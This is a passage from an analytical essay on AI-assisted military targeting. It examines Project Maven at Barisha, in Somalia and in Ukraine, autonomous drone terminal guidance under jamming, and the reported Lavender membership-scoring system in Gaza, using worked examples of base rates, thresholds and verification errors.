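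### What the detection at Barisha established

According to Shabibi, Maven contributed one fact, that there was a vehicle on the road. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Manson describes a demonstration of this kind of software in which James Bond rides a motorbike through a market while labels such as "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" appear. Manson says the program is "simply just identifying what is in front of you".

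US forces inferred everything else from what the van and the men did. The table lists these inferences, based on the Pentagon's account and NPR's later findings.

| Claim | Basis at the time | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is on the road | Maven's reported detection; the troops' own observation | Nobody disputes it |
| It is coming to join the fight | It turned towards the compound at a junction where US forces had just fought combatants | Barakat says this was the shortest way home |
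| The men ignored a warning | The van kept going after shots landed about 15 metres ahead of it | The driver had two or three seconds to react |
| The van carried weapons | A pilot reported further explosions after the first hit | The Pentagon could not establish what had exploded and found no evidence of weapons |
| The men were still a threat on foot | They ran towards the compound without raising their hands | Barakat says he was holding a wounded friend |

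The military's case relied heavily on the warning shots. In NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), a Central Command spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said that people with no business there would normally have stopped and turned round, whereas the van accelerated towards the helicopter. NPR later calculated from distances in the file that, even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to stop on an unlit road. Hardly anyone could have done so, whether fighter or labourer, so the failure to stop is almost no evidence of which he was (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Dana Pittard, a retired general, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves but said that a driver's instinct might be to put his foot on the pedal. Before firing the warning shots, the troops had also let the van drive 165 metres along the road, which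 would have taken about 25 seconds at the same speed.

The van's direction was better evidence, because fighters do come to the aid of a besieged leader and US forces had met some at that junction moments before. The strength of that evidence depends on how many ordinary vehicles used the road at that hour, and detecting one vehicle does not establish that base rate.

Urban's explanation of the second attack, on the men who had fled the van, contains a mistake about status. Central Command inferred hostile intent partly from their failure to raise their hands. Fighters raise their hands to surrender, but a civilian has nothing to surrender, so the missing gesture could count against these men only if they were already known to be fighters. Even if they were fighters, one of them may have been too badly wounded to defend himself. By Barakat's account, one of the cousins had collapsed with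 shrapnel in his legs, and Barakat was cradling him when the helicopter fired again. Whether the wounded man could still defend himself was a separate question that nothing established about the van could answer.

Central Command classed the three as "enemy combatants", though it accepted that they had not opened fire. It judged the claim of civilian casualties not credible and ruled out a payment to the families. Its investigators never spoke to Barakat. An analyst whose summary is in the file had recommended a short top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as belligerents, "if the existing intelligence so supports". Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of anyone producing the annex. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reported a second review, which was to make a "final determination" of the men's status. The Pentagon never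 released the results, according to Shabibi.

Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the first review concentrated on whether the troops had acted reasonably given what they knew, and did not properly assess whether they had made a mistake. This difference matters when testing a score for legal status. If testers took the Pentagon's label as the truth, they would mark a program correct for giving the men in the van a 95% chance of being fighters. The program could look well calibrated while repeating the labellers' errors.

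People made the same kind of inference before Maven existed. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, found in declassified US files that a vehicle's speed was the reason for a strike in May 2017. In Raqqa in December 2016, the US-led coalition watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection would prevent some of these deaths. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) quotes a Maven team member who wrote that the ten civilians killed by a 2021 drone strike in Kabul would still have been alive if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Maven was not used in that strike. The claim is plausible when observers have missed something visible that bears directly on status, like a small child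 in a courtyard. At Barisha, however, troops did see the van, and a sharper picture of the three men inside would not have shown why they were on that road.

### The Somalia figures

Somalia was one of the first places where the US military used Maven. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation on Airwars' site, the software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. They were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group whose members often travel in ordinary vehicles.

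The Nation's *Death From Above* describes two strikes that show how little can be learned from the class "car" about the people inside. One killed four men driving through a village in Lower Shabelle in the afternoon, including an employee of Hormuud, Somalia's largest telecoms company. The other, from an Amnesty International investigation, hit three civilians driving with a suspected member of al-Shabaab. From above, each was a car with four men inside. In the second case, even if the attackers had been certain about the suspect, they would still have had to identify the other three passengers and judge whether the strike was proportionate.

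Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the counts from Shabibi's investigation. The ratios and deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
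| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least about 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Shabibi notes that more strikes are consistent with Maven's purpose, since the Pentagon wanted to find more targets and attack them faster. But several other things changed at about the same time.

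Early in 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike. The looser rules also took effect some months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes time under both strict and loose rules.

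The "after" period is just as hard to interpret. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found it could help them spot people and vehicles, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Some of the 153 strikes therefore took place while the software was installed but switched off, and nobody outside the military knows which of the others it influenced.

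Researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of the rules by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They would need a record for each strike of whether Maven was running and what the operators did with its detections. The US military may not have such records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer had said publicly that computer vision helped to find targets for that night's strikes. Asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described.

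Missing records also make it impossible to confirm advocates' claims that Maven has reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi found no evidence for these claims.

The death counts are uncertain too. The two Airwars minimums add up to 104, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate counts only cases where Airwars graded the reporting as fair or US forces confirmed the harm, so the before-and-after figures probably include weaker allegations. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, so observers can mistake one country's strike for another's. The official figures are hardly more reliable. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the entire campaign, and in 2019 US Africa Command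 maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

A similar comparison for the present campaign would be even harder. Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*).

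### Ukraine, where the label says more

A Russian tank advancing on a Ukrainian position is a much easier case. It is military by nature, and destroying it will nearly always bring a definite advantage. Once software correctly recognises it, the main things left to check are whose tank it is and who is nearby.

Better recognition is therefore worth more here than it was in Somalia. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of the tanks on a stretch of front are lawful targets, but only 30% of the pickup trucks. Suppose also that 90% of a recogniser's labels are correct, and that none of the objects it mislabels is a lawful target. Then about 86% of the "tanks" on an officer's list are lawful targets, and 27% of the "pickups". If engineers raise the recogniser's accuracy to 99%, those shares rise to about 94% and 30%. Even a perfect recogniser could not raise the share for pickups above 30%,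 because recognising a pickup doesn't show whether it is a lawful target.

Maven had its breakthrough in Ukraine. By May 2022, Kraus reports, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently using it to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, a name that avoided any suggestion that the United States was fighting Russia. The points often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Corps shared 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest, or one every five and a half minutes around the clock. An officer described agreeing with the algorithm ("Accept. Accept. Accept.") in quick succession.

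How worrying that rhythm is depends on what was in the boxes. An experienced officer can probably confirm a column of tanks in an open field at a glance. A house or a van needs a different kind of check, but the software offers the same button for all of them. Even tanks can be misidentified, because a good decoy looks like a tank and gets that label. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys all hinder Maven.

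The time stamp was useful because it showed the Ukrainians how old the sighting was, but they could not tell from it whether the object had changed hands or civilians had arrived since then.

Palantir also has a small team in Kyiv that adapts its software to front-line needs, according to The Insider. But *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), which reviews the war in Ukraine as one of three main cases, cautions that it is difficult to identify a decision aid's precise role in a particular attack without privileged access.

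More is publicly known about recognition and tracking on the drones themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI as playing a partial role, helping to analyse footage, recognise and track targets, and navigate, including over the last stretch of a flight. According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said that AI is used almost everywhere but can make mistakes.

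Jamming explains much of the interest in automating the last stretch of a drone's flight. When a drone comes close to its target, Russian or Ukrainian jammers may cut the radio link to the pilot. According to a *Financial Times* report that Euromaidan Press summarised, a Pentagon contract pays for 33,000 small computers, made by Auterion, that let a drone continue without the link and track a moving target from up to a kilometre away. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported in January that drones on both sides sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack on their own. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* describes the same practice at Ukraine's new military AI centre, where humans "still pull the trigger".

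### Where the label is right and the attack is wrong

Soldiers are the clearest example of people whose legal status can change while their class stays the same. An enemy infantryman is a lawful target while he advances, retreats or sleeps, but not once he surrenders. His uniform, shape and often his position stay the same, so a recogniser would be as correct to label him "soldier" after he drops his rifle as before.

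Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" to be out of the fight. The words "should be recognized" mean that an attacker who fails to look is still bound by the rule. Surrender requires a clear sign, and running away is not one. Raised hands and a white cloth are visible, but wounds are harder to judge. A man lying motionless in a trench may be unconscious, dead, asleep or hiding from the drone, and a wounded man who is still firing remains a lawful target. An observer may need to watch for some time to tell these apart, and operators of attack drones rarely wait that long.

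Medical vehicles create the opposite problem to pickups, because they may look more military than they are. An army can turn an armoured carrier into an ambulance, and the label "armoured vehicle" will still fit. The red cross signals the ambulance's protection but does not create it, so the ambulance remains protected when mud or a camouflage net covers the emblem. If soldiers misuse the ambulance for attacks, its protection normally ends only after the enemy has given a warning and, where appropriate, reasonable time to heed it. A program trained only to recognise armour could not represent the vehicle's medical use, its protection or whether a warning had been given.

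Civilian cars in Ukraine pose the same difficulty as in Somalia. If soldiers reach the front in the same vans that villagers use to leave it, "van" is as weak a clue here as it was at Barisha. A vehicle near the front is more likely to be in military use, but it may instead be carrying people who are fleeing.

A tank looks the same after it is captured. If Ukrainian troops capture a Russian tank, a Ukrainian drone that attacks it based only on its model would be attacking its own side. The law of distinction does not protect the tank from Ukraine's own forces, though they have practical reasons not to hit it, but the tank has become a target for Russia. Markings may show which side has the tank, if the crew has painted them on and the camera can see them.

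An abandoned tank may still be a military objective, because the enemy could tow it away and repair it. Destroying a burnt-out hull that nobody could use again would bring no definite military advantage, so the hull fails one of the two parts of the legal test, even though detectors would still classify it as a tank. Striking an empty wreck only wastes a drone, but a strike could also kill people sheltering inside, people stripping the wreck for parts, or a wounded crew member who never got out.

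These cases seem rare compared with working tanks, which is why the label is so useful. But a recogniser's test results will not show them as errors. Software that correctly names the type of vehicle in photographs of a captured tank, an ambulance and a wreck scores three out of three.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports that Ukraine is offering allies its large database of battlefield drone footage to develop new systems. Such footage should be very good for teaching software what vehicles look like in snow, smoke and woodland. It is much less useful for establishing legal status, because footage from a drone that explodes on impact ends before anyone can inspect what it hit.

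### After the link is gone

A pilot who sees a soldier raise his hands on the live video can turn the drone away. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone may still have the picture, but whether it turns away depends on how its software uses that picture. Tracking software only checks whether an object is the same one it was following a moment ago. A soldier who surrenders is still the same object, so the software keeps following him, and a better tracker does so more reliably.

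Engineers could train a separate recogniser for visible signs of surrender or medical emblems, but its errors would matter a great deal, and it would still have only the image. When the link is broken, the pilot cannot pass on a radio message that a unit has agreed to surrender or that friendly troops have taken a tank, or a scout's report that civilians are sheltering behind a vehicle. The drone can still detect some changes in appearance near the target, but not changes that don't show in the image.

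The time involved is short but not trivial. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 36 seconds to cover the kilometre over which the Auterion kits can reportedly track a target. If a target's status changes at an average rate *r*, the chance that it has changed by time *t* is

P(changed) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

Suppose that a tank's status changes on average once in 30 days, and that soldiers under drone attack surrender or become incapacitated at a rate of 2% a minute. The chance of a change during those 36 seconds is then about 0.001% for the tank and about 1.2% for the soldiers. Both rates are invented, and the soldiers' rate would probably rise as the drone approached, because hearing it would give them a reason to surrender. The comparison still shows why the same tracking equipment is a smaller legal risk against armoured vehicles than against people on foot.

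The duty to call off an attack depends on what becomes apparent to the attacker, and when the link is down, the pilot can't see the target through the drone's camera. The people who launch the drone therefore have to consider beforehand what might change after they lose contact. They could limit unsupervised attacks to tanks in areas that civilians have left, or have the drone break off when the link fails. Breaking off would protect a surrendering soldier, but it would let any jammer defeat the drone, which is the problem the kits were meant to solve.

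One reported test also removed the human choice of target. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said in June 2026 that ten drones had flown in a preprogrammed "Terminator" mode in 2024, without a live video link. Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* reports that reconnaissance after the test found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

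If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, nobody was watching when the soldiers died. The later reconnaissance could show their class (Russian soldiers), but it could not easily show whether one of them had already been wounded or had put his hands up, and no pilot could have reported it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike on the school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

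A working link lets a person notice a change of status, but they may still misinterpret what they see. At Barisha, the helicopter crew could see the men leave the van but mistook three people running from an explosion for attacking fighters.

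## Lavender: scoring people as members of armed groups

The software at Barisha and in Ukraine labelled things that a camera could see. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender to rate people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Belonging to a group's fighting force can make someone a lawful target, so a membership score indicates legal status much more directly than the label "van" does. But an officer can't check the score by looking at an image, because it depends on phone records, personal contacts and somebody's decision about who counts as a member.

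### What +972 Magazine reported

The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published in April that year. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that they had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

By their account, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost all of them a rating from 1 to 100. It had learned the features shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched for those features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

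At first, analysts used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

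The officers said the only remaining check on a junior suspect was that he was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. checked dozens of suspects a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. A separate rule limited how many civilians an attack could kill.

The rating needed for an attack also changed. B. said that when the list of targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

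In earlier wars, officers investigated a few dozen senior commanders at length before bombing them at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to Abraham's sources, the army decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, whatever his rank. Officers could not have investigated tens of thousands of people at that length, and Lavender made it possible to supply the names the policy required.

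Some of the officers defended the system, including B., who had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair point about any single decision, since grieving and overworked analysts make mistakes too. But those analysts could not have approved nearly as many attacks without the software, so a lower error rate per decision would not necessarily have meant fewer civilians on the list.

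### The military's account

In a statement to the *Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

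The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, on 18 June and last updated it in October 2026. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to attack after considering legal and humanitarian questions. The procedure forbids identifying a person as a target solely because he is in the database.

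Michael Schmitt largely accepts this picture in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He treats Lavender and the Gospel, a companion tool that suggests buildings, as a starting point for analysts. In his example, the army intercepts a call from a suspected Hamas member's phone about a coming rocket attack. An analyst uses Lavender to retrieve everything known about that person, then judges whether he is a lawful target. Overlooked intelligence is a common cause of mistaken attacks, and Schmitt thinks that failing to use such tools could sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

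Schmitt's analyst starts with a suspect and uses the database to learn more about him, whereas Abraham's sources describe software that started with the whole population and produced a suspect, whom an officer then confirmed.

Schmitt also replies to the criticism of 20-second checks, arguing that reviewing Lavender's output is only one step and that critics have to look at the steps that follow. This answers the criticism if somebody later examines the person's status again. The legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), say this happens. They call the tools "a very preliminary" part of the process and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the recommendations in a "target room". According to Abraham's sources, however, once a junior suspect was confirmed to be male, the remaining review concerned civilian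 deaths, and nobody asked again whether he was a fighter. Schmitt has no first-hand knowledge of how the army used Lavender, and calls reports of analysts accepting its output without further assessment "especially troubling".

UPI (2024) questioned the army's distinction between a database of operatives and a list of targets. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The distinction may depend on the word "confirmed", in which case the important question is what confirmation involved.

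### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Much of the dispute arises because the army mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate if units departed from the directives in the first weeks of the war.

The accounts conflict on whether the army had software that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups, and evidence from before the war supports Abraham's. In a lecture in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the presentation and believes the tool was either Lavender or something with the same underlying technology. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used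 its digital tools in the war, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The officers also differ about timing. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. But the approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the expansion to "everyone" on those lists came a few weeks after that. If E. is right, the bombing of junior members may have been ending just as the army adopted the lists. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the software marked. It does not show how many of them the army attacked, or how many attacks it would have carried out without the software.

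According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, senior army officers had argued about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. The NZ Herald's version of the investigation includes the army's reply that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. This is consistent with B.'s account, since B. was an officer and signed off on recommendations after 20 seconds.

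Critics have since drawn stronger conclusions. In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates the law of armed conflict. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Judging how far the army's conduct supports either conclusion requires facts that only the army can release, such as the sample check, the thresholds it used and a record of which attacks followed from a rating.

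### Why the rating is not a probability of lawful status

If Lavender worked as Abraham's sources described, a man rated 80 would resemble known militants more closely than a man rated 60. His rating would not mean that 80% of the people rated 80 were militants, unless the ratings were calibrated. The Unit 8200 lecturer said that his team ranked the results and then chose a threshold, a method that depends only on the order of the results.

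The training method may widen the gap. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software a list of known members and a much larger group of people about whom they have no confirmed answer. That larger group contains civilians, but also members whom the army has not yet discovered. The software learns to tell who resembles the people on the list. In the simplest case,

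P(on the list | features) = *c* × P(member | features)

where *c* is the share of all members who are already on the list. If the army knew 6,000 of 30,000 members, *c* would be 0.2, and a man who was 90% likely to be a member would have only an 18% chance of being on the list. To recover the 90%, developers need to know how many members there are altogether, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

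The formula also assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. If the list was mostly commanders, the software would have learned how commanders use their phones and then searched for junior fighters, who may use theirs quite differently. Even the basic method is uncertain, because Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden University, describes Lavender instead as ordinary supervised learning, in which people label every training example.

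Whatever the method, deciding whom to list as a member was partly a legal decision. Hamas runs a government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. According to the army's statement of the law, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", or takes a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker who digs people out of rubble for a Hamas-run ministry does not meet either condition.

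Treating a civil defence worker as a member of an armed group is a bigger step than treating the cook as one, because the cook at least worked for an armed group. No reading of the law discussed so far would make a civil defence worker a lawful target because of who pays his salary. If he is on the list used to train the software, it would be working as designed when it flagged his colleagues.

The effect extends to people with no link to Hamas. After an air strike, civil defence workers probably make and receive many calls and travel towards the damage, and a nurse or a man looking for his brother might do the same. The source from the training team said more generally that training on such workers' communications made the software more likely to select civilians by mistake.

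Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about the West Bank, where the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups". Human Rights Watch has no evidence that such definitions entered Lavender's training data, but if they did, the effect would be similar.

Other cases are harder to label. One officer asked whether someone who helped Hamas without pay counted as an operative, and whether someone who had left the group did. As with the cook, the army would have had to choose a definition of "operative" even if it had known all the facts about both people.

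The reported 90% also depends on whether the check tested for affiliation with Hamas or membership in its military wing. Abraham writes that it measured "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the other 10% to be people outside the military wing. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the 37,000 were affiliated with Hamas, but that a fifth of those worked only in its civilian branches. Then 3,700 people would have no affiliation and another 6,660 would be civilian employees. Only 72% of the list would belong to the military wing, even though 90% would be the correct figure for affiliation.

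### The arithmetic of screening a population

Even on B.'s more favourable reading, an error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means that 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 400 people, chance alone would give a margin of about three percentage points either way, which puts the number wrongly marked between roughly 2,600 and 4,800. These figures assume that the sample was typical of the full list, which it may not have been if officers later lowered the threshold or widened the definition.

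The check did at least measure the right kind of rate, the share of people selected by the software who were really members. Developers often report other figures, such as the share of members a program catches and the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Both can look excellent even when a large share of the people on the list are not members.

As an invented example, suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, 3% of whom belong to an armed group. The software correctly flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

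| | Number of people | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Others | 970,000 | 9,700 | 960,300 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 36,700 | 963,300 |

Of the 36,700 people on the list, 9,700 (26%) are not members. Non-members outnumber members 32 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces many false alarms. The total happens to be close to 37,000, but none of these figures is an estimate for Lavender.

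A developer could also describe this software as 98.7% accurate, since it classifies 987,300 of the 1,000,000 people correctly. That figure is nearly useless here, because a program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate. For errors to fall to 10% of the list while the software still caught 27,000 members, it could wrongly flag only 3,000 of the 970,000 others, or about 0.3%.

The probability that a flagged person is a member also depends on whether the analyst starts with a suspect or with a population. In this example, a member is 90 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 90. For a random resident, odds of 3 to 97 become about 2.8 to 1, or 74%, which is the share of the list that is correct. For someone who was already 50% likely to be a member because of an intercepted call, the same flag gives odds of 90 to 1, or about 99%, unless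 the call was already one of the features behind his rating. The same software could therefore be a good aid in Schmitt's example and a poor one for searching a whole population.

### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold flags more members, but also more people who are not members. The next table continues the invented example. Its middle row is the case worked through above, and the other rows assume plausible error rates for a stricter and a looser threshold.

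| Threshold | Members caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct | Wrong | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 21,000 | 1,940 | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |

The last column understates what happens when an officer lowers the threshold. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,500 members and 19,400 non-members, so about 93% of the new names are wrong. Most of the members who resemble known militants are already on the list by then, and the people left to add are mainly civilians who resemble militants a little.

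An officer who lowers the threshold to get more targets by the evening adds exactly these people to the list. If the army had found that 92% of the list was correct at the high threshold, and he still relied on that result, he would be applying it to a group in which the great majority were wrongly listed.

A strict threshold also makes an army miss more enemy fighters. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025, *Israel Law Review*) gives an example in which requiring every incriminating feature would make 99% of identifications correct but miss half of all targets. Wolf thinks commanders have to quantify both kinds of error and weigh them. The presumption of civilian status limits how much weight they can give to missed fighters, since a large number of them is not evidence against any particular man.

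Abraham's sources describe two changes as moving the bar. Officers sometimes accepted a lower rating, and at other times "a Hamas operative was defined more broadly", after which the software began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. In principle, a new sample check would expose the first change, because more people in the sample would turn out not to be members. It might miss the second. If the checkers also used the broader definition, they would count a police officer as a correct result, and the reported accuracy could stay at 90% or even rise.

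In the same example, suppose that half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the middle threshold are women and that all members are men. A perfect male check would then remove 4,850 names and reduce the errors from 26% of the list to 15%. That is a real gain for 20 seconds' work, but the other 4,850 are civilian men, who pass the check and stay on the list.

### Three stages and their errors

The false alarms in these examples all come from the rating, but an attack can also go wrong before or after the rating. Wolf uses the reports about Lavender to identify where, without assuming the reports are true. The process has three main stages, and in Wolf's view the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at each.

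| Stage | Question | Possible errors | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which classes of people may be attacked? | Treating a civilian group as a lawful target | The same legal scrutiny as for any attack |
| Classification | Does this person belong to such a class? | Features that civilians share; a threshold that is too low; software faults; an officer who approves too readily | Measuring false alarms; better features; a higher threshold; a human check on something new |
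| Identification and location | Is the person at this place the one on the list? | A phone in someone else's hands; a mistaken face match | Identifiers closely tied to the person; stricter matching; a human check before the attack |

Nothing in the reports suggests that Lavender had a role in legal qualification. People decided that members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad were lawful targets, and Wolf assumes they did so as they would have without any software. But the training data also affect whom the software looks for. If the lawyers approved "members of the military wing" and the data team's list included civil defence workers, the software was searching for a class that no lawyer had approved. Legal qualification would therefore have to include checking the training labels against the legal definition.

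Programs usually classify people indirectly. Wolf distinguishes the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from a proxy that tends to go with it. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies, but Hamas fighters mostly do not wear one, so software has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's hypothetical example with ten proxies, someone who shows all ten is 90% likely to be a target, someone with nine might be 75% or 80% likely, and someone with eight 70%. A single contrary feature, such as being a woman, could cut the figure to 0.1%.

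Wolf interprets Lavender's rating as a probability of this kind, but simply counting features would not reliably produce one. A militant's brother may have the same address and contacts as him and belong to the same family chat group. Their kinship is an innocent explanation for all three features, so software that counted each as separate evidence would rate the brother far too high. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives by mistake.

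For Wolf, the first precaution at this stage is to establish the rate of false alarms. The sample check that Abraham describes was an attempt to do so, whatever its faults. The rate also helps to show which further precautions are feasible, because it determines how many civilians they would spare. Halving the rate would take 100 civilians off the list for every 1,000 people flagged if 200 of them were civilians, but only five if ten were. At the reported 10% it would remove 50 per 1,000, or 1,850 from a list of 37,000, and an army would need a strong reason to refuse a delay that achieved that. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that there has been no indication of any process for correcting the model during its use.

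According to Wolf, an officer who reviews the output can help by looking at some of the underlying data and asking whether the result seems plausible, or by checking a feature that the software has not used. Checking that the target was male was an example of the latter. A more useful check would separate fighters from the civilians who resemble them, for example by asking whether anyone had reported seeing the man with a weapon or with a named unit. This check would take much longer than 20 seconds, and sometimes there would be no answer.

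Finally, on identification and location, Wolf cites the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the attackers had chosen one building and struck another. In Gaza, similar errors reportedly involved phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a member of Hamas had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a person on the list got home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool with this function, and concluded that phone location data is not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

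Errors at this stage reduce the confidence that a rating can justify. Suppose a rating is right about the owner of a phone in 90% of cases, and the owner still has the phone in 85%. The chance that the person in the house is a member is then about 77%, ignoring the few cases in which the phone has passed from one member to another. Staff who reviewed a sample of files could not have detected these errors, because a file can be right about the man it names without showing who had his phone that night.

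### What a face match can confirm

Face recognition looks like a remedy for the identification errors that arise when people give their phones to someone else. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) examines what would follow if Lavender received face recognition data. The *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Israel was using face recognition in Gaza on images from checkpoints and drones, but it is not known whether the results reached Lavender.

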